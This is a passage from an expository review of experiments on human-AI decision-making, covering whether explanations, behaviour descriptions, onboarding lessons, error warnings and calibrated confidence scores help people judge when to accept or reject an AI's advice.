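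About 100 people took part in each condition. Some worked alone, and the rest saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence score. Among those who saw the recommendation, some also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, and others saw explanations of the two leading answers. The explanations were highlighted words and phrases for the reviews, and short written arguments adapted from a preparation book for the LSAT questions.

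On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score. When they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, they were right 88% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations never improved accuracy significantly over showing the recommendation and confidence score.

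On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the average. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, a gain of 1 point on the cases it gets right cancels a loss of about 5 points on the cases it gets wrong. People also had limited room to improve on the reviews the AI got right. With only the confidence score, they scored 89% overall, so they must have got at least 87% of those reviews right, even if they caught every one of the AI's mistakes.

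When the AI was unsure, the researchers explained both of its leading answers, hoping people would think twice. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy didn't rise. Someone who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer themselves. On the reviews, highlights chosen by a researcher worked no better than the AI's own.

Explaining the recommended answer raised people's accuracy on book reviews by 5 points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could classify those reviews correctly without help. Seeing the AI make obvious mistakes may have taught them to rely on it less.

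Few participants seem to have used explanations to check the AI's reasoning, which is the usual argument for providing them. In a sample of written comments from people who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them for this purpose. Participants saw the right answer after every case, so the explanations can't have failed here for lack of feedback, which Berger and colleagues' re-analysis linked to poor results from explanations.

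### Answers that are easy to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves joint accuracy only if it helps people verify the AI's answer, and that it needn't show how the AI found the answer. Suppose an AI names the exit of a maze that can be reached and highlights a route to it. People would take a long time to find a route themselves, but they can quickly check whether the highlighted one hits a wall. A passage from a trusted source saying that Einstein was born in Ulm also lets people verify an answer about his birthplace. Highlighting praise in a review doesn't help in this way, because people still can't tell whether the whole review is positive.

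A person who can check every answer perfectly will accept the AI's right answers and work out the rest herself. If she is as accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong as on any others, joint accuracy is

j = a + (1 − a)h,

where a is the AI's accuracy and h is her own. Even a poor AI can then help. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and another's from 50% to 55%.

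In the earlier two-type example, someone who checks the AI's answers perfectly reaches about 95% accuracy, compared with 87% for someone who knows only which type of case the AI gets wrong more often. The person who checks judges each answer on its own evidence, so she doesn't need a mental model of the AI.

To test their theory against earlier work, Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from published experiments by whether the explanations allowed people to verify the answer. People achieved complementarity in all five tasks where the explanations allowed this. They did not achieve it in 21 of the other 24 tasks, and in the remaining three they also achieved it without explanations. This fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were known. A stronger test would first measure how quickly and accurately people can check an answer with each explanation, and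 then predict which explanations will help.

### When checking is worth the effort

Even a checkable explanation is useless if people don't check it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Their framework is verbal, but a simple version in symbols is that a person checks if

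(q − p)B > c.

Here p is the chance that the AI is right, q is the chance that the user gets the right answer if she checks, B is what a right answer is worth to her, and c is the effort of checking. A good explanation lowers c, but on an easy task c is already low, so the explanation makes little difference.

The researchers tested this in five studies with mazes. Each maze had four exits, only one of which was correct, and a simulated AI was right 80% of the time. In most conditions with an explanation, participants saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

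| What the researchers changed | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Highlighted the route on an easy or medium maze | No clear change |
| Highlighted the route on a hard maze | Fell |
| Gave written directions ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting, on a medium or hard maze | Rose |
| Turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, on a hard maze | Fell to 0% |
| Raised the bonus for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents, on a hard maze | Fell |

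Written directions were no better than no explanation, although they described the same kind of route as the highlighting. The 0% comes from only 15 people, who each saw three wrong recommendations, but it suggests that people will reject advice when its flaw is easy to see.

With these bonuses, people may have little reason to check the AI's answer. If checking raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 100%, it is worth 10 cents when the bonus is 50 cents and 0.2 cents when the bonus is 1 cent. If the AI is right 99% of the time, checking is worth at most 0.5 cents, even with the 50-cent bonus. People who know how accurate the AI is may therefore check less as it improves.

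These results support the claim that people reject advice when they see a flaw, but the researchers made sure every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A film review has nothing like a maze wall to make an error that obvious, and Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real AI systems don't provide such ideal explanations.

Another way to encourage checking is to make it harder to accept advice without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such measures, called cognitive forcing functions. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. An AI that was right 75% of the time gave them advice with explanations. Depending on the forcing function, they had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to see it.

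When the AI was wrong, people working without it picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the advice and explanation at once and 27% for those with forcing functions. But overall accuracy was almost the same in the two groups that received advice, at 57% with forcing functions and 56% without them. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, these figures imply that forcing functions lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when it was right. Everyone who received advice also received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations themselves helped.

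### Learning from the AI and learning about it

The experiments so far mainly measure the decisions people make while looking at explanations. Like outcome feedback, explanations may also teach people to do the task better themselves. This learning from the AI is different from learning about it, which means working out how much weight to give its advice.

An invented example shows that either kind of learning can help. Two people's estimates of house prices are typically off by $200,000, and an AI's by $100,000. The people's errors are independent of the AI's, and at first each person averages their own estimate with the AI's.

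| | Typical error alone | Weight on the AI | Typical error with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $200,000 | 50% | $112,000 |
| After learning from the AI | $150,000 | 50% | $90,000 |
| After learning about the AI | $200,000 | 80% | $89,000 |

Their final estimates improve by about the same amount, but only the person who learned from the AI would do better without it.

In *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration*, Jiang, Argote and Singh (2025) measured what 288 participants learned about predicting house prices and about using an AI's advice. Transparent models, particularly ones with simple rules, improved the predictions participants later made without the AI. Black-box models and more complex transparent ones did more to keep participants from underweighting the AI's advice.

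The best design therefore depended on how skilled the person was at the task. People who were weak at it did best with a transparent model of moderate complexity, which helped with both kinds of learning. Strong performers, who had less to learn from the AI and were more inclined to wrongly discount its advice, did best with a black box.

Jiang and colleagues count better weighting of the AI's advice as learning about the AI. But people may weight the advice better just by getting a better sense of how reliable the AI is on average, without learning its error pattern.

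People who learn from an AI may also learn its mistakes. In a pilot for the apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who had seen the model's two-feature formula made initial estimates closer to its predictions, even before they saw those predictions. The researchers suspect that these participants had absorbed the formula. That would help with ordinary apartments, but someone who has learned to add $350,000 for every bathroom will make the same mistake as the model on an apartment with three bathrooms, so she can't use her own estimate to detect the model's error.

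### Visual puzzles and logic questions

An explanation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 students puzzles in which they had to find the shape that completed a pattern. For each puzzle, students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either a written argument or a heat map of the parts of the image that had most influenced the AI. They could change their answer at each stage.

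| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanations didn't help students catch mistakes. When the AI was wrong, students were right 34% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 65% to 62%. The sample was small, and no group reconsidered its answers without an explanation, so the rise in confidence may have come partly from reconsidering.

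The same researchers got a very different result with LSAT questions. They divided 80 students into four groups and gave each student ten questions, six of which the AI answered correctly.

| What students saw | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
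| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped students accept right advice and correct wrong advice, as the usual argument predicts. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit questions about written arguments better than questions about shapes. Students can compare each step of an explanation with the text of the question, so the explanations may have made the answers easier to check.

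However, Fok and Weld had classified written explanations of LSAT answers as unverifiable, based on the experiment by Bansal and his co-authors. The expert explanations here came from that experiment, and they helped much less than the language model's. Whether people can verify an answer may therefore depend on the particular explanation as well as the type of task. The evidence on catching mistakes rests on only four wrong answers, so one or two unusually revealing explanations could have made much of the difference. No students answered the questions alone, so the experiment can't establish complementarity, even though the best group beat the AI's 60%.

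### From one answer to a recurring error

An explanation can help people recognize a recurring error only if it shows what the AI's wrong answers have in common. When the AI's route passes through a wall, people can tell that this answer is wrong, but that doesn't help them predict which maze the AI will get wrong next. The maze studies contained no such pattern, because the researchers had spread the AI's errors evenly across mazes with short, medium and long solutions.

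The apartment formula was more informative because it treated every bathroom in the same way. Someone who understood why the model overpriced one apartment with three bathrooms could predict that it would overprice the next one, and could even have worked this out before the model made any mistakes. Yet participants who saw the formula corrected such mistakes less, so people may need a prompt to look for cases that a rule handles badly.

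Whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it shows the AI's real reasons, matters more when people are looking for a pattern in the AI's errors than when they are checking one answer. If a passage proves where Einstein was born, it doesn't matter how the AI found the answer. But if the areas a program highlights on scans have nothing to do with how it reads them, a pattern in the highlights won't predict its next error. Fok and Weld think that in a single decision faithfulness matters less than whether people can verify the answer, but they accept that faithful explanations may help people understand an AI's capabilities over time.

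Accurate explanations could help people find an error pattern much faster. In the assembly-line game with seven visible features, a first error left 21 possible two-feature rules. An explanation that correctly named the two features responsible would have left only one. Such explanations would help most if memory is the main obstacle, because people would no longer have to compare many past errors.

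The feature also has to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Suppose the program that struggled with scarred lungs highlighted the scars. It was right on half of those scans, so a highlighted scar would give a doctor reason to look more closely but wouldn't prove a mistake. A doctor who knew that scars can resemble pneumonia might suspect the problem after one or two scans. Someone without that knowledge would need to see the right answers for many more scans, including some without scars, to learn that highlighted scars were a warning.

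None of these experiments tested whether explanations teach people an error pattern in this way. To find out, researchers could give an AI a recurring error, show all participants the right answers, and show only some of them explanations that point to the cause. They could then remove the explanations and test which group was better at recognizing when to reject the AI's advice on new cases. A developer who already knows the pattern could describe it to users instead of leaving them to infer it from a series of explanations.

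## Telling people in advance where the AI fails

A developer who has tested an AI on thousands of cases may already know which kinds it gets wrong. Telling users before they start would save them from slowly finding the pattern themselves. They would still have to recognise those kinds of cases and come up with better answers than the AI's.

*Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability* (Masalonis, 2003) tested this with air traffic controllers in a real-time simulation. The controllers used an automated tool to look for conflicts between aircraft. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less reliable in "free flight" scenarios, where some aircraft departed from their flight plans. Before the experiment, Masalonis gave one group a small amount of training, telling them the tool would be less reliable in free flight.

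The trained controllers trusted the tool less in free flight, so their trust had become more specific, in Lee and See's sense. But their overall performance was no better than the untrained group's. They reported conflicts more often, both when there was one and when there wasn't. Reporting more conflicts doesn't necessarily raise accuracy. In an invented example, a controller checks 100 pairs of aircraft that are in conflict and 100 that aren't. If she catches 80 conflicts and raises 10 false alarms, she is right 170 times. If she reports conflicts more readily, and catches 90 with 20 false alarms, she is still right 170 times. The change could still be worthwhile, since a missed conflict is far more dangerous than a false alarm.

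Trained controllers also said they accepted the tool's judgements without question more often, which was usually appropriate. So the training changed how they saw and used the tool, but didn't make their decisions more accurate. Perhaps knowing that the tool performs poorly with aircraft that leave their flight plans doesn't help a controller predict where those aircraft will go.

### Behaviour descriptions

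A description can also appear on screen when a person needs it. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants spotted fake hotel reviews, labelled satellite images or identified birds. For each task, some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw both the recommendations and descriptions of the AI's behaviour.

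Each participant judged 30 cases. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only 2 of 5 cases from one group it handled poorly and 1 of 5 from another.

| Task | AI right on 2 of 5 | AI right on 1 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Reviews under 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
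| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

Whenever a case belonged to a group the AI handled poorly, a sentence beside the case gave the AI's accuracy on that type of case or how often the AI confused the two classes. Participants therefore only had to decide how to respond to the pattern, without having to remember it or work out whether it applied.

People who saw the descriptions were more accurate than people who worked alone, by about 14 percentage points on reviews and about 8 on birds. On birds they were also more accurate than the AI, so they achieved complementarity. On satellite images the three groups did about equally well. People working alone got about 90% of those images right, so an AI that was right on 73% could do little to improve their accuracy.

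These gains overstate the effect of the descriptions because they are measured against people who had neither the descriptions nor the AI. Cabrera and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between people who saw the AI with descriptions and people who saw it without them.

The clearest evidence for the descriptions comes from the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart on their own, but did worse when they saw the AI's recommendations. Those who also saw the description did significantly better than those who saw only the recommendations, so the description undid harm caused by the AI's advice. Descriptions made no significant difference for the wrens, perhaps because people who confuse two species themselves can't make use of knowing that the AI does too.

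Cabrera and colleagues also found that people with descriptions relied more on the AI for ordinary cases, where it was right 95% of the time. People who see descriptions beside only some cases can infer that the AI does better on the rest. On reviews, most of the gain came from ordinary cases. People with descriptions beat people working alone by roughly 20 points on these cases, compared with roughly 13 for people with only the recommendations, but the difference between the two groups with AI was not significant.

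It is more puzzling that the descriptions didn't help with the weak groups of reviews. A review is either real or fake, so anyone who reads that the AI gets 20% of such reviews right can get 80% right by always choosing the opposite answer, without any skill at spotting fakes. A participant who did this for both weak groups and accepted the AI's answer everywhere else would get 26 of the 30 reviews right, or 87%. Participants with descriptions averaged about 70%, less than the AI's 73%.

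Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Students in Jones and colleagues' study were similarly reluctant when they followed a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row. A description that added "so the opposite answer is usually right" might have worked better. Accuracy in this group rose by about 0.6 points with each review, so some participants may have worked this out as they went. The descriptions had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again.

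He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) also failed to improve people's use of AI advice on fake reviews. In their experiment with 234 participants, debugging the AI improved neither people's estimates of its performance nor their reliance on it. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) had a more encouraging result when people managed a changing situation with an AI's support. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites that work in arguing that guidance should help most when people and AI are good at different kinds of cases. That was true for the woodpeckers but may not have been for the wrens.

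### Choosing which failures to teach

Someone has to find an AI's weak spots before anyone can describe them, and a long list of failures would be hard to remember. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated the search in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. By onboarding, they mean a training session that people complete before they start using the AI.

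Their method grew out of a 2022 study in which they taught people with examples. Each example represented a region, meaning a group of similar cases where the AI made many mistakes or did much better than people. Participants had to describe in their own words what the cases in each region had in common. Only half got this right, and those who did performed significantly better, as in the assembly-line game. This gave the researchers a reason to supply the descriptions themselves.

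The newer method starts with past cases for which the researchers know the right answer, the answer people gave alone, and whether people used the AI's answer when they could. A program turns each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases lie close together. A region is the set of cases within a certain distance of a central point. It can also depend on the AI's answer. For example, a region could be night-time images in which the AI detects no traffic light.

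For each possible region N, the algorithm compares two rules, "use the AI's answer" and "ignore the AI". The gain from a rule r is

G = Σ [ℓ(yᵢ, current answer) − ℓ(yᵢ, answer under rule r)],

summed over the cases i in the region. Here yᵢ is the right answer, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The current answer is the one people reach with their existing habits, so G is the number of mistakes they would avoid, on balance, by following the rule.

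These invented figures show how this differs from looking for the AI's worst failures.

| Region (100 images each) | AI right | People right alone | What people do now | Best rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways at night | 90 | 70 | Ignore the AI | Use the AI | 20 |
| City streets in rain | 50 | 80 | Ignore the AI | Ignore the AI | 0 |

The AI is much worse on rainy streets, but people already ignore it there, so a lesson about rain wouldn't help them. The algorithm searches for cases where people rely on the AI too much or too little, which may include cases where the AI is excellent.

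A case is either inside a region or outside it, which makes it hard to improve a region by small adjustments. The algorithm therefore gives each case a membership score between 0 and 1,

sᵢ = σ(C(γ − dᵢ)),

where dᵢ is the case's distance from the centre, γ is the region's radius, C is a large constant and σ is the logistic function. The score is close to 1 well inside the region and close to 0 well outside. The algorithm then adjusts the centre, the radius and the weight of each dimension in the distance to maximise

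J = Σ sᵢgᵢ − λ × penalties,

where gᵢ is the gain on case i and λ sets the weight of the penalties. A region incurs a penalty if it contains too few cases or too many, or if the same rule isn't best for enough of them. The algorithm adds regions one at a time, counting only the mistakes that would remain after people followed the earlier rules.

A language model then writes a description of each region from captions of 15 cases inside it and 5 outside. The algorithm tests the description by finding the outside case that fits it best and the inside case that fits it worst, then prompts the model to revise it using both cases. In one example, a region contained night-time highways without cars. The first description left out the absence of cars because captions mention cars only when they are present. After the model compared the region with a busy city street at night, it described the highways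 as uncongested.

In each lesson, the person judges one case from a region, sees the AI's answer and learns whether each was right. She then reads the rule and the description, sees how accurate people and the AI are in the region, and can look through more examples. At the end, she repeats the lessons whose cases she got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks: spotting traffic lights in blurred road images, and answering multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. When a case fell in one of the regions, some participants also saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI, and the reason for it.

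| Condition | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI and recommendations, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On traffic lights, people using the AI were 5.4 points more accurate with the lessons than without them, a statistically significant gain. With the lessons, they were also more accurate than either the AI or people working alone, and they took 5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8. Adding recommendations to the lessons didn't help.

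The lessons also gave people extra practice at the task, which could explain some of the gain. To test this, another group practiced with feedback on cases from regions chosen by a different algorithm, but got no rules or descriptions. This group reached 80.4%, which was not significantly better than having no lessons. But it wasn't clearly worse than the full lessons, since a difference of 2.2 points could easily be due to chance with about 50 people per group. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the lessons as a whole help than that the rules do.

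The lessons made no difference on the multiple-choice questions. Recommendations without lessons seemed to lower accuracy, though this could have been chance. The AI was 20 points more accurate than people, so there were few kinds of question on which they should have ignored it. GPT-3.5 also explained its answers and sometimes wrote that it couldn't answer from the information given, so participants already had some warning of its mistakes.

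All participants who used the AI, with or without lessons, saw a card showing its accuracy on groups of cases. For traffic lights, the card listed 86% for images with none and 62% for images with one to four. Nobody could use those figures directly, because anyone who knew an image's group would already know the answer. The card's figure for images without cars (83%) was easier to use. Developers could easily overlook this difference when they choose groups from their own records, which include the right answer for every case.

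Even a good set of rules needs upkeep, since an update to the AI can make a description wrong.

### General warnings

Telling people only that the AI makes mistakes is much easier. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such warnings in three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. They classified 60 samples with an AI's advice and then 25 without it. The AI was always wrong about one kind of sample, which made up 10 of the 60, and right about the rest. Its mistakes were easy to see by looking carefully at which colour was more common.

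The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors later, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning of errors and bias | 17% | 14% |
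| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning of errors and bias | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI | 4% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, people who were warned followed the AI's wrong advice less often. They also repeated its mistake less often after the AI was gone, although this difference was not statistically significant in the first experiment. The difference between wording the warning as "20% wrong" and as "80% correct" was not significant either, so the evidence that wording matters is suggestive at best.

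In the third experiment, the warning barely reduced errors while the AI was on. Warned or not, people with its advice made about eight times as many mistakes on these samples as people without it. Once the AI was off, people who had read the warning no longer differed significantly from people who had never used the AI, but unwarned users still did. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from absorbing the AI's bias. That may be right, but the warned and unwarned users didn't differ significantly from each other, so this experiment alone is weak support.

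In the first experiment, participants who started with no information about the AI's accuracy gave the best estimate of its error rate, 22% when the true rate was 17%. But they also followed its wrong advice most often. Their good estimate of its average reliability didn't help them avoid an error that recurred in one kind of sample.

A general warning doesn't identify which advice to reject, so it can improve accuracy only if people can find the mistakes themselves once they look. Mistakes were easy to find in the tissue samples, and warnings in the first experiment didn't lead people to reject right advice. On a harder task, the same warning could make people reject right and wrong advice alike, as in the two-type example. Extra information about each recommendation doesn't reliably prompt people to look for mistakes either. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation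 in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), showing more of an aid's reasoning made people less likely to reject right advice from an unreliable aid, but didn't stop them accepting wrong advice from a reliable one.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score shows a person how likely the AI is to be right on each case. In the two-type example, suppose the screen shows "95%" beside the AI's answers on type A cases and "55%" beside those on type B. The person, who is right 75% of the time, accepts the AI's answer when the score is above 75% and gives her own when it is below. She gets 87% right without needing to know that there are two types.

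This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that the AI is right on 95% of the cases it scores at 95%. If it showed "85%" on type B cases, she would accept those answers too, and her accuracy would fall back to 79%. Developers can correct such scores by checking them against cases with known answers, but they have to repeat the check when the cases change.

Scores need resolution as well as calibration, just as trust does. If the program that did poorly on scarred lungs showed "80%" beside every scan, its scores would be perfectly calibrated, but a doctor who saw them would know no more than Anna did.

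People also have to compare the score with their own chance of being right, which they may misjudge. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with law-school admission questions, adding probabilities to the AI's answers hardly changed students' accuracy.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) describes a much larger experiment that measured how people respond to scores at every level. The 1,501 participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. For each of 30 statements, they saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024. They could search the web, and they saw the right answer after each statement.

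If the AI gives a statement probability x of being true, someone who simply follows it will be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Agarwal and colleagues compared this with V(x), people's accuracy when they saw that probability.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy from following the AI | People's estimated accuracy, V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
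| 81% | 81% | 79% |

Participants improved accuracy when the AI was unsure but reduced it when the AI was confident, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. When they were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI's probability would add only 0.1. These participants would therefore have gained more from understanding their own mistakes than from understanding the AI better.

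### Assigning cases by confidence

If the AI's confidence shows whether it or a person is more likely to be right, a computer can assign the cases the AI is confident about to the AI and the rest to people. In the two-type example, the AI would answer type A and the person type B, and they would reach 87% accuracy without anyone learning anything about the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this rival approach in a second experiment, with 40 new statements for each participant. The estimates of V(x) implied that the AI should decide whenever its estimated probability that a statement was true fell below 33% or above 69%. In one version, people saw the AI's probability for each statement left to them. In another, with slightly different cut-offs, they knew only what share of those statements were true.

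| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI, every statement | – | 73.3% |
| People, every statement | No AI probability | 68.9% |
| People, every statement | One of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| People, every statement | AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No AI probability | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | AI's exact probability | 74.9% |

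People who saw the AI's probability for every statement did better than people without it, but slightly worse than the AI alone. Letting the AI decide the statements it was confident about and leaving the rest to people did better than either alone. Also showing people the AI's probability for the remaining statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Averaged over all statements, including those the AI decided, people spent 20 seconds per statement when they saw the probabilities and 16 when they didn't.

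Assistance added so little because the statements left to people were those on which the AI was uncertain, and a probability near 50% provides almost no information. Using the probabilities better wouldn't have helped much. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a statistical model combining each participant's judgement with the AI's probability in the best way would be right 75.3% of the time, barely more than the 74.9% from dividing the work.

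However, that calculation used only two numbers for each statement and didn't account for the statement's subject. If GPT-4o had been overconfident about football statistics, for example, a person who knew this could have beaten the benchmark. The experiment didn't teach anyone where the AI's probabilities were misleading, so it compares automatic assignment with showing people scores, not with the lessons that Mozannar and colleagues designed.

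The conclusion also depends on whether the AI is allowed to make decisions without a person. Vicente and Matute point out that the European Union's AI Act requires human supervision in high-impact areas. If a person has to make every decision, the AI's probabilities are useful because they raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Three coarse levels, like traffic-light colours, worked as well as exact figures.

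People's skills matter too. If they combined their own knowledge with the AI's probability perfectly, they would never do worse than the AI, and there would be no reason to take any decision away from them. These participants were amateurs, and training about the AI might help professional radiologists more. Agarwal and colleagues mention an earlier study in which radiologists judged their own evidence well but gave the AI's too little weight.

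The method also assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This is a good approximation when people and the AI make largely separate mistakes. In this experiment, the correlation between their judgements was only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. If people and the AI shared more evidence, two statements with the same probability might need to be handled differently, and the best division of work would be harder to predict.

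People have less to add as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with access to the web. On its own, it judged 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best division of work would leave 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would improve accuracy over the AI alone by 0.4 points, down from 2.3. Showing people the newer model's probability and letting them decide every statement would give 83.0% accuracy, which is lower than the AI alone. These projections assume people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. When the researchers checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors, they found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

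Assigning cases by the AI's confidence works worst where the AI is wrong but its confidence doesn't drop, because those cases are still assigned to the AI. If the lung program showed "80%" beside every scan, a computer would assign it all 100 scans and 80 of the answers would be right, compared with 88 when Ben read the scarred lungs himself.
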